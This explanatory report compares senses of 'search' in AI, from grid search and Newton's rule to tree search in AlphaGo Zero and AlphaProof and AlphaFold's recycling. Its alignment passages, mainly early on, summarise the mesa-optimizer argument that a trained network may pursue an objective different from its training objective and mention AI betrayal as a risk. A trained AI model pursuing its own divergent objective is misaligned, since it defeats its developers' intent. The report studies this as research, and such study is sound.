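# Three senses of "search" in AI: generating and testing candidates, refining one answer, and learned value estimates

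## What a search consists of

In artificial intelligence, search is the process of finding a good answer among many possible ones. Early programs for puzzles, theorems and chess produced possibilities, checked them and kept those that passed. A modern chess program compares thousands of lines of play before it moves. People have since applied the word to systems that work quite differently. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, runs one predicted shape back through its network and refines it on each pass. A value network, trained on the results of many earlier games, estimates in a single step how good a new position is.

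The meaning of "search" matters to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers hold that strong problem-solving requires choosing among predicted consequences, and that a machine that does this well is dangerous by default. In a written conversation with fellow AI researcher Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky described hard problems as searches for a state that scores well when one function computes its result and another grades that result. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), argues that in practice an AI achieves impressive feats only by searching for actions that fulfil desires about the future or by imitating humans. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo had doubted that strong problem-solving was tied to real-world goals, and expected that a theorem-proving AI could far surpass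 people without having any. Critics also cite AlphaFold as a counterexample, but whether it is one depends on what counts as a search and what is being searched.

### The parts

Newell and Simon, two founders of AI research, gave the classic account of search in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. We have a problem when we know the test but our generator does not immediately produce something that passes it. In chess, for example, anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves. A chess program therefore generates the available moves and evaluates them using approximate, often mistaken estimates of where each line of play will lead.

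A search has five parts. The first is a space of candidates, where a candidate is one possible answer, move, plan or proof step that the process can represent and assess. A generator produces candidates from that space, and an evaluator gives each one a score or a verdict. A selection rule uses the scores to decide which candidate to keep or develop further, and a stopping rule determines when the process ends. In this report, "generate-and-evaluate search" means any process that produces several candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose among them.

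The choice of search space can matter more than how that space is searched. Newell and Simon give the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover it exactly. One could try every arrangement, but counting colours settles the question without trying any. The missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no exact covering exists. Newell and Simon suspected that this solution still involves a search, but through ways to describe the problem instead of arrangements of dominoes.

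The generator determines how large the search becomes. If every step offers B continuations and the search looks D steps ahead, there are B^D lines to consider. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead gives 729 million lines. A more selective generator reduces that number. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes searched trees of a million branches or more, whereas Newell and Simon cite evidence that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred. Grandmasters can search so little because they recognize patterns on the board. Newell and Simon estimate that master-level play requires around 50,000 of these patterns, and they concluded that the amount of search does not measure the intelligence being shown.

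Stopping rules vary widely, and some searches have none. *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search* (Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues, 2012), written mostly by behavioural biologists, mentions a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient to its source and may then just keep oscillating around it. The "secretary problem" is at the other extreme. Applicants of differing quality appear one at a time in random order, and the only decision is whether to accept the current one or keep looking, so the search strategy consists entirely of a stopping rule.

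A system can also pick a good move without most of these parts. A policy is a rule or network that maps a situation, such as a chess position, to a move or to probabilities over moves. "Recapture whenever you can" is a crude policy. A value estimate is a number that predicts how well things will turn out from a situation or after a given move. It might be 0.8 for a position from which White should win four games in five. In a search, a policy can help the generator and a value estimate can serve as the evaluator, but a policy can also choose moves without any search.

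Search can happen while a network is being trained, when the finished network is used, or both. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its answers to many examples improve. At run time, the finished network handles new cases, ordinarily with its weights fixed. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, illustrates the difference with chess openings. A program could contain a memorised book of the best opening moves. A much shorter program could in principle find the same moves by searching through their consequences in every game, though it would take more computation to run.

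### The square root of 2, three ways

The square root of 2 is 1.41421 to five decimal places. It is easy enough to calculate by hand that a reader can follow every step of a method.

In a simple generate-and-evaluate search, the candidates could be the eleven numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.0. The evaluator squares each one and measures how far the square is from 2. The square of 1.3 is 1.69, a miss of 0.31. The square of 1.4 is 1.96, a miss of 0.04, and the square of 1.5 is 2.25, a miss of 0.25. The other eight candidates miss by more than these three, so a selection rule that chooses the smallest miss picks 1.4.

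The scores can also guide a second round. Since 1.4 is too low and 1.5 is too high, the root lies between them. A test of the nine values from 1.41 to 1.49 finds that 1.41 is the closest, and its square differs from 2 by 0.0119. The two rounds take 20 tests in total, while testing every hundredth from 1 to 2 would take 101.

Newton's rule needs no grid. It starts from any positive guess x and replaces it as follows:

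x → (x + 2/x) / 2

If x is too small to be the square root of 2, then 2/x is too large, because the two numbers multiply to 2. The root lies between them, and the rule moves to their midpoint. Starting from x = 1, where 2/x is 2, it moves to 1.5. There 2/x is 1.3333, and the midpoint is 1.4167. The next step gives 1.41422. If the square of x misses 2 by e, the square of the next number misses by (e/(2x))², so the misses shrink quickly, from 0.25 to 0.0069 to 0.000006.

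Newton's rule uses feedback at every step, since the gap between x and 2/x reflects the remaining error and sets the size of the correction. But it never compares candidates. It keeps one current answer and repeatedly replaces it with a revised version, which is called iterative refinement.

Now suppose somebody has already solved two cases and knows that the square root of 1 is 1 and the square root of 4 is 2. A straight line through those two points has the formula 1 + (n − 1)/3. For n = 2 it gives 1.33 without any trials or corrections, but this is a poor answer, whose square misses 2 by 0.22. More work at run time won't improve it, because the line gives 1.33 every time. Another solved case does help. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5, and a line through that point and the first one gives 1.4. The method is very inaccurate far from the solved cases, and the original line puts the square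 root of 100 at 34.

As with this line, most of the work behind a trained network is done beforehand, in collecting examples and fitting the network to them. Working out each answer afresh is called direct optimisation, and learning a map from cases to answers in advance is called amortised optimisation.

None of the three methods concerns the consequences of an action. The grid search scores 1.4 by its square, which is a property of the number itself, and choosing 1.4 changes nothing in the world. A driver who chooses between two roads by estimating the arrival time on each is searching over outcomes, which means choosing among options by comparing their predicted results. The roads are the candidates, but the driver scores the predicted result of taking each one. The grid search has every part of a generate-and-evaluate search, but it is not a search over outcomes.

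It isn't obvious how many of the three methods count as search. Newell and Simon discuss a similar contrast for the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could substitute numbers for X and test them, which they decline to call intelligent. Or one could rewrite the equation by subtracting CX from both sides, subtracting B, and then dividing by A − C. Each step changes the previous expression to remove a difference between the equation and the form of a solution. They count this as search too, with a search tree that has only one branch at each step. Under this generous usage, Newton's rule is also a search.

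Hutchinson and colleagues take a stricter view of search. They could not agree on a one-sentence definition, but they listed the key components: a goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, adaptive variation of position (in space or some other dimension) and often a stopping rule. Walking straight to a visible target does not seem like search to them. They compare the subject index of a book to a lookup table, which exists so that nobody has to repeat a search. A single-step choice between options does not qualify either.

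By these standards, the straight line resembles the index, and Newton's rule resembles the walk to the visible target because it converges on the root from any positive starting point. Even the first eleven tests are doubtful, because no result affects which number is tested next. The second round fits the standards much better, because earlier results determine where to look.

### Optimizers, selection and control

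Alignment researchers needed a sharper definition because they wanted to ask whether a trained network might itself contain a search. Most later discussion starts from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system".

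"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, whatever its behaviour looks like from outside. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm, so it optimizes nothing. The optimizer was the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. Similarly, a training algorithm produces an image classifier by searching through possible weights for ones that give few errors, but the resulting network does not, in general, search for anything itself. When a trained network is an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and calls the training algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. The two can have different objectives, and after training the network's own objective drives what it does.

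Of the three ways to find a square root, the grid search fits the definition easily because it has a space, a score and a process that looks for the best score. The straight line does not fit. Newton's rule is a borderline case, because its formula comes from the equation x² = 2 but it never scores any number. Hubinger and colleagues also count learning algorithms among their leading examples of optimizers. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, keeps one set of weights and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers the error, so it is iterative refinement with an explicit objective. Their "search" is therefore broader than generate-and-evaluate search, and a system can be an optimizer in their sense without comparing rival candidates.

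They were also less sure than many of their readers that search is the right thing to look for. They are ultimately worried about a system that pushes towards some coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to make coherent objectives likely, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of things and that the definition admits only one of them. A selection process can try many options. Demski's model case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs an option and gets a score for it. It can construct any option in the space, an option's quality does not depend on what the algorithm tried before, and only the final output matters.

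A control process takes only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses sensor readings to adjust its course, and each adjustment affects which adjustments are possible later. It gets partial feedback along the way, but the full result comes too late for it to change course.

This affects how to measure success. For a selection process, one can compare the chosen option with a random one from the same space. *Searching for Search* measures optimization in bits. Picking one answer out of 2^N candidates takes N bits, so picking 1.4 from the grid of eleven takes about 3.5 bits. A missile has no such list of candidates, so one has to imagine the paths it did not take and decide which of them to count.

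Demski then moves from the bottle cap, which has essentially no sensors or actuators, to more complex systems. A thermostat has both, and uses them to detect and correct the temperature when it is off. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a more complicated one might contain no single part that represents the target. Plants are like very complex thermostats, and achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. A guided missile may have a simple model of the world for tracking its target, but it probably steers by fixed formulae without searching over possible courses. Demski is not sure about actual missiles, but one that works this way is not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it models the world and works towards a goal within the model.

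A chess program is also a controller, since it plays each game once and every move counts. But to choose a move, it considers and evaluates many possible moves. Demski calls putting a selection process inside a control process the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. Such a system clearly looks like an agent, though Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhat before they reach this point. This matters for safety because a powerful controller with no search inside might still do serious harm, though not by explicitly planning a betrayal.

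Demski offers no formal definition of selection and control, and finds problems with the obvious ones. One is that selection processes get perfect feedback on each option and controllers do not, but chess programs select moves with only rough evaluations, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Demski prefers the definition that only the final result matters in selection, while control has to do well throughout. However, natural selection seems plainly to be a selection process, and every generation's survival is at stake while it runs.

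Newton's rule is also hard to classify. It counts as selection by most of Demski's criteria, because a bad guess wastes only time, anyone can start again from a different number, and only the last value matters. But it never chooses among candidates, and it follows a single path of guesses, which resembles control.

Demski ends up half inclined to treat selection and control as two ways of analysing a system, with some systems needing both. A chess program, for example, can be judged as a selector by whether it finds the moves that rate highest in its own model of the game, and as a controller by whether it wins against a real opponent. Its model limits how well its search can do against that opponent.

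## Generating and evaluating candidates: tree search in games and proofs

Monte Carlo tree search is one of the few methods that nearly everyone calls a search. *Searching for Search* lists it among the clear cases and natural selection among the disputed ones. Game programs use it to choose moves, and several theorem provers use it to find proofs. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, using the results so far to choose which part to extend next.

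### Choosing a move in Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The first player has 361 options, and there are nearly 130,000 ways to place the first two stones, so a program can examine only a tiny part of the tree of possible moves. In *CS 181V*, a set of university lecture slides, Rhodes (2020) describes the basic method as a loop of four steps: select a position in the tree, expand it by adding its continuations, simulate play from there, and back up the result to the moves that led to that position. In older programs the simulation was a "rollout", in which the program played quick, rough moves to the end of the game and recorded who won.

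AlphaGo Zero replaces rollouts with a neural network (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). The network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a prior for each move, a probability reflecting how promising the move looks before any search. The other is a value, which estimates the current player's chance of winning. The network's values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, but the examples here use a scale from 0 to 1.

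Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every position s along the way, it takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and "total visits" is the sum of these counts over all moves from s. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. P(s,a) is the prior, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

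When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and supplies priors for the moves available there. The program adds those moves to the tree with zero visits. It then goes back up the path, adding 1 to each move's visit count N and including the new value in its average Q. At each level, the program switches the value to the other player's point of view, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

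Suppose the search has run ten simulations from a position with two moves, A and B, and that c = 1. A has a prior of 0.7, 8 visits and an average value of 0.50. B has a prior of 0.3, 2 visits and an average value of 0.55. The square root of 10 is 3.162, so the scores are:

A: 0.50 + 0.7 × 3.162 / 9 = 0.746

B: 0.55 + 0.3 × 3.162 / 3 = 0.866

The next simulation therefore explores B. Say it reaches a new position that the network values at only 0.10 for the player choosing between A and B. B's average drops to (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.40. There are now eleven visits in total, and the scores become:

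A: 0.50 + 0.7 × 3.317 / 9 = 0.758

B: 0.40 + 0.3 × 3.317 / 4 = 0.649

The search now turns to A because of the predicted result. The extra visit to B also lowered B's score, but not by enough to cause the switch on its own. If the network had valued the new position above about 0.43, the search would have stayed with B.

The rule may still select B again, which guards against a single misleading evaluation. If A's average stays at 0.50, A's score falls with each visit while B's slowly rises, and the two are level at 0.70 after five more visits to A.

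In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At full strength, it picked the move with the most visits. A move can have a high average score from one or two lucky evaluations, but it collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well as the search goes deeper. The program then kept the part of the tree below the chosen move for its next turn and discarded the rest.

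The search may never try a good move if the move's prior is too low. With c = 1, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 has an exploration term of only 0.04 after 1,600 visits to other moves. In training games, the program adds random noise to the priors at the current position so that it might try any move. The priors come largely from past searches, because training adjusts the network to match those searches.

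After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. It has the exact rules of Go, so it can compute without error which position follows from a sequence of moves. It can only be wrong about which moves the players will choose and who will win.

### Searching for a proof

Proof search also grows a tree, with statements to prove in place of board positions. Many current provers work in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A proof starts from a goal, the statement to prove and its assumptions. The prover applies a tactic, a command that carries out a step of reasoning and may create new goals. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

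*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of proving that, for whole numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic "induction k" splits this goal in two. The first is the case k = 0, which is the assumption that n ≤ m. The second is to show that if the claim holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. A theorem from Lean's library removes the 1 from both sides, leaving the claim for k, which the prover can assume.

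A prover needs only one tactic that works on a goal, but if that tactic splits the goal, the prover has to prove every part. A proof by induction, for example, needs both the base case and the inductive step. Researchers call the choice between tactics an OR node and the split into parts an AND node.

Some goals can't be solved separately. To show that some even number is greater than 3, a prover can leave the number blank and work on two goals: the number is even, and the number is greater than 3. If it solved these separately, it could choose 2 for the first and 5 for the second. Lample and colleagues' program therefore looks for shared blanks and only splits goals that don't depend on each other.

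Lample and colleagues point out three ways proofs are harder to search than board games. The number of possible tactics is unlimited, unlike the legal moves in a game, so a language model has to suggest some. A game program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, but when a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the prover has to prove all of them. A weak move in Go or chess does not necessarily lose the game, whereas a bad tactic often leaves an unprovable goal, on which the prover may waste much of its effort.

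Some early neural provers used scores to guide a tree search without predicting whether a proof would succeed. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the method that GPT-f introduced in 2020. A language model suggests proof steps, and the program always expands the unexplored proof state with the highest score. The score is the logarithm of the combined probability that the model gave to the steps leading to that state. If the model gave the first step a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.4, the combined probability is 0.2. The score depends only on these step probabilities and does not estimate whether the remaining goals are provable.

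Lample and colleagues added such a prediction with a "critic" model that estimates the probability that the system can prove a given goal. In each round, their algorithm, HyperTree Proof Search, selects a partial proof that includes every part of every split. It then samples tactics for the goals still open, tries them in the proof system and keeps the valid ones. A solved goal gets the value 1, a goal whose tactics have all failed gets 0, and the critic estimates the rest.

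When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the program multiplies the subgoals' values and backs up the product as the tactic's value. If a tactic leaves two subgoals with values of 0.5 and 0.1, the tactic gets 0.05. For simplicity, Lample and colleagues assume that the chances of proving the subgoals are independent.

They also tested how much the critic contributes by removing it and giving open goals a fixed value of 0.5. The share of theorems proved fell from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of mathematical identities, and from 57.4% to 52.2% on test theorems in Metamath, another proof system. The critic's predictions helped, but the search still proved more than half of each set without them. The reduced version did keep a crude kind of prediction, because it multiplied by 0.5 for every open goal, which gave 0.5 to a branch with one goal left and 0.25 to a branch with two.

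The full system found long proofs, including a 117-step proof of an identity about tangents. On miniF2F, a benchmark built mainly from school mathematics competitions, it proved 41% of the test problems, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean with a method adapted from AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that takes the current proof goals in Lean as text, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will take.

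The selection rule has the same form as AlphaGo Zero's, but Q now depends on the length of the remaining proof. If a goal needs T more tactics, including the one being considered, then Q is γ^(T−1), where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a tactic that finishes the goal at once scores 1, one that begins a five-step proof scores 0.66, and one that begins an eleven-step proof scores 0.35. The search therefore favors tactics that seem to lead to short proofs.

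At each new proof state, AlphaProof samples a limited number of tactics and merges those that lead to the same state. It samples more tactics at states the search returns to repeatedly. This is one way to search when the number of possible tactics is unlimited.

When a goal is split into parts, AlphaProof uses the value of the hardest part, whereas Lample and colleagues multiply the parts' values. If the parts need 12 and 3 steps, the split counts as 12. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two would be more natural, but their choice encourages the system to split goals evenly, since parts of 8 and 7 steps count as 8 even though they also take 15 steps in total. The search also tends to work on the hardest unproved part first, which makes sense because work on the easy parts is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

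AlphaProof can save any proof state and return to it later, so it does not have to commit to a tactic the way a Go program has to commit to a move. It therefore keeps a single tree for the whole attempt, until it finds a proof or a disproof or runs out of budget. In Demski's terms, its search for a proof is entirely selection, because a bad tactic wastes only time.

Lean's kernel, the trusted part of the program, checks whether a proof is correct. Hubert and colleagues run every finished proof through Lean again as a separate file and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check is about as exact as any in AI, but it applies only to the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F because some of its statements were false as written and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything can be proved from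 contradictory assumptions, so a valid proof that starts from them doesn't show that the intended problem has been solved.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the first step was to generate and evaluate candidate answers. DeepMind's language model Gemini proposed hundreds of them, and AlphaProof searched for a disproof of each for up to ten minutes. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

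AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6, the last of which only five human contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

AlphaProof found these proofs using both tree search and further training, which took two to three days for each of the three problems. A language model generated variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and updated its network with what it found. The Olympiad result is therefore evidence for search combined with learning, and does not show how well either would have worked alone. On an earlier set of Olympiad problems, longer search alone helped, but the extra training helped more.

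### Where AI proof stands in late 2026

AI systems have since moved from competition problems to research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes solutions to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it in parallel, and that Lean verified the proof.

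Some current provers search explicit trees. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic whose most basic component is a Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits the prover with gold-medal performance on the 2025 Olympiad and with formal solutions to open Erdős problems.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built a smaller prover whose tree search runs inside Lean. They found that as training went on, the search made fewer decisions, while each tactic did more work and called more automatic solvers. A short path through the tree can therefore require a lot of computation, so the number of branches does not measure how much a prover searches. Their program also replays a proof from the start after the tree marks the theorem as solved, because a tactic may have deferred part of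 the proof.

Other strong provers write a whole proof in one pass, or act as agents that write Lean code, read the error messages and fix the code. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that two agent systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes Numina-Lean-Agent as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with extra tools for Lean.

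*LeanMarathon* (2026) compares its own agent system with Aristotle on turning the results of two research papers into complete Lean proofs. On one paper, Aristotle worked for 40 hours and left gaps at the two deepest steps, while LeanMarathon finished the proof in 8,513 lines. LeanMarathon also finished the other paper, on which Aristotle made almost no progress. LeanMarathon's developers ran this comparison, and it tests whole systems, so it is weak evidence about the value of tree search itself. It does suggest that a good tree search is not enough for very long proofs.

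It is unclear whether OpenAI's strongest systems use explicit trees. When an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 Olympiad, the company credited general-purpose training and longer thinking but withheld the technical details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the published prompt behind a later proof, which included an instruction to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents. Such agents could carry out a generate-and-evaluate search by trying rival ideas and dropping the weak ones, even if no program stores a tree or computes visit counts. But they could also be working on different parts of one plan, so the use of parallel agents does not show that the system searches this way.

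### What the scores measure

The tree searches in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof score each candidate by what follows from it. AlphaGo Zero scores a move by the positions it leads to, and AlphaProof scores a proof tactic by the goals that remain after it is applied.

A position's value in Go is a guess unless the game has ended, and a bad guess can lose the game. AlphaProof's estimate of the remaining steps is also a guess, but Lean checks each tactic and the finished proof, so a bad estimate can waste time or leave a theorem unproved but can't get a false proof accepted.

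The outcome in Go is a win or a loss, and it depends on how both players continue. AlphaGo Zero learned its values from games against itself, so they predict the result of a game between two players like itself. The outcome in proof search also depends on what the program does next. Lample and colleagues' critic estimates whether their system will find a proof, not whether the statement is true, so a true statement with a very difficult proof should get a low value.

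Lean checks a finished proof by its contents alone, just as the grid search for the square root of 2 checked its candidates. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards, whereas a move in Go is winning only because of how the game can continue from there.

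## Revising one answer: AlphaFold's recycling

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. A chain could take an astronomical number of shapes, and older programs searched through many of them to predict the right one. Rosetta, for example, samples many shapes and scores them with a hand-designed energy function. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a blind prediction contest in 2020, beat all such programs by a wide margin. It works mainly by drafting one shape and revising it.

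### What goes in and what comes out

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose main input is a protein's sequence, the list of its amino acids in order. The system looks in databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. It can also use templates, the known structures of a few related proteins.

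The aligned sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may favour a matching mutation in the other, so their columns in the alignment tend to change together. AlphaFold relies heavily on these clues. Its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than about 100 adds little.

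AlphaFold outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens, along with estimates of the prediction's accuracy. One estimate, pLDDT, rates the accuracy of the structure around each amino acid, and another, pTM, rates the accuracy of the overall shape. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

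The network has two stages. The first, the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks that each update two tables. One table holds information about the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. The distances between amino acids have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. The Evoformer's connections pass information among the three pairs in each triangle of amino acids, so the network can learn to produce consistent distances, although its design doesn't enforce this.

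The second stage, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, places all of them at the same point, and then moves and rotates them over several rounds. The module lets the chain break during these rounds so that every part of the protein can move at once.

### How recycling works

After the structure module predicts a structure, AlphaFold runs the whole network again with its own results as extra input. *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information* (Gut and Lemmin, 2024) lists the results it feeds back: the predicted structure, the table of pairs, and the network's processed version of the sequence information. The original inputs also go in again, and the weights stay the same. By default, AlphaFold repeats this three times, for four passes in total, and returns the structure from the last pass.

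Recycling is iterative refinement, like Newton's rule for the square root of 2. AlphaFold calculates confidence scores, but recycling does not use them to choose between the new structure and the old one.

Training has to prepare the network for both an empty start and a nearly finished draft. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, an essay by one of the work's peer reviewers, explains that the number of passes varies at random during training and that only one pass supplies the error signal that adjusts the weights. *Emyx* (2026) describes the same method for a newer network that generates proteins. For each training example, the program picks a random number of recycles, runs the network that many extra times, and computes the adjustment from the final pass alone.

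This saves a lot of computation, because training does not trace errors back through every pass. For the same reason, training does not directly reward an early pass for producing a draft that is poor in itself but useful to later passes. Since any pass may be the last, the network learns to give the best structure it can each time.

Recycling, unlike Newton's rule, is not guaranteed to converge. *Operator Learning Meets Numerical Analysis* (2023) tracked the accuracy of AlphaFold's predictions for up to 20 passes on proteins from a later round of the contest. The predictions settled on average, but not so reliably as to show that building convergence into the network wouldn't help.

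Some versions stop when the answer stops changing. *Proteome-scale Deployment of Protein Structure Prediction Workflows on the Summit Supercomputer* (2022) describes a program that compares the predicted distances between amino acids before and after each recycle, and stops if the change is below a threshold. The limit is 20 recycles, or fewer for long proteins. The comparison measures only how much the two structures differ, so the program keeps the newer one even if it is worse.

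A standard AlphaFold run also includes a small generate-and-evaluate search. Jumper and colleagues trained five versions of the network. For each protein, they ran all five, each refining its own candidate structure, and kept the candidate with the highest predicted confidence.

### The drafts along the way

Jumper and colleagues also studied how a structure develops inside the network. They froze the network's weights and trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks to convert the information in that block into a structure. Four passes through the network produced 192 intermediate structures, which they describe as the network's successive beliefs about the most likely structure.

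After the first few blocks, these structures mostly improve smoothly, a little at a time. The network finds the final structure of LmrP, a protein of 408 amino acids, within the first few layers. It needs nearly its full depth for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, even though ORF8 has only 106 amino acids. Jumper and colleagues do use the word "search" for ORF8, writing that the network "searches and rearranges secondary structure elements" (local pieces such as helices and sheets) "for many layers" before it settles on a good structure.

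The AlphaFold paper reports a series of shapes, each replacing the one before. This counts as search in Newell and Simon's broad sense. It does not show a generate-and-evaluate search, but the method could hardly have revealed one. Each added structure module produces a single shape, so even if a block held information about two competing arrangements, the output would show only one.

*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* speculates that the structure module could do something more like a search. In each round, the network projects a set of points into the space around each amino acid and compares them with points from the others to decide which amino acids should influence each other. If the network had not yet located a fragment of the protein, it could scatter points over a wide region in one round and, if one of them matched, concentrate them there in the next. The essay calls this a form of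 search and says it might explain why proteins like ORF8 take so long, but it gives no evidence that the network has learned to do this.

### How much recycling contributes

Recycling can correct a prediction that starts out badly wrong. Yin and Pierce (2024), in *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy*, studied how well AlphaFold predicts where an antibody attaches to its target. They modified ColabFold, a faster implementation of AlphaFold, to save the structure from every pass, and made 25 predictions for each of 426 complexes. About half of the predictions that were good after three recycles had been incorrect before recycling.

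In one case, AlphaFold predicted how a small antibody attaches to the poison ricin. The error at the contact surface fell from 17.98 ångströms on the first pass to 10.90, then 2.52 and finally 1.45. The antibody's most variable loop, which is often the hardest part to predict, was already within 1.4 ångströms of its true shape on the first pass, so recycling mostly moved a well-predicted piece into the right place.

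However, that is half of the successes, which were uncommon. With the standard AlphaFold program, the top-ranked prediction was good for just 18% of the complexes. Across all the predictions, the antibody's position improved only slightly.

More recycling does not always help. A later version of AlphaFold raised the maximum number of recycles from 3 to 20, and 36% of its predictions on 41 newer complexes were good, compared with 23% for the earlier version. But when Yin and Pierce limited it to 3 recycles again, its success rate did not change. They think the gain probably came from its additional training. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* likewise found no significant difference when AlphaFold used ten recycles on small antibodies. However, *ColabFold* reports that extra recycles often improve a structure and that they helped to fold some artificial proteins with no known relatives.

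These results make sense if most of the refinement usually happens in the early recycles. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) says that three recycles are typically enough for well-folded proteins. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) found that in ESMFold, a related program, the internal representation of each amino acid barely changes after the first recycle. By then, its similarity to the final version was at least 0.9998, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction.

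Adiyaman, Edmunds and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of protein tertiary and quaternary structure predictions*, tried refining finished structures. They gave AlphaFold its own contest entries for 16 difficult proteins as templates. By a measure of local accuracy, 87.5% improved when AlphaFold also had related sequences, and 81.25% improved without them. The gains without related sequences are more informative, because new information about related proteins could not have caused them. Almost all of the 47 structures from other leading groups also improved.

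It is less clear which of the recycled outputs matters. When Gut and Lemmin put a structure of their choice in the slot for the previous prediction, it had a negligible effect. Adiyaman and colleagues supplied their structures through the template input instead, a different route into the network. The processed tables may therefore carry more information from pass to pass than the predicted structure does.

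Accounts also differ somewhat on how much the original AlphaFold needs recycling. Jumper and colleagues say that it contributes markedly to accuracy. But *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* interprets their experiments as showing that removing recycling did little harm as long as the structure module kept its method of comparing points in space, while removing both did considerable damage. If so, recycling and this method are partly interchangeable, which is plausible because both refine the structure.

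### An optimizer written out as layers

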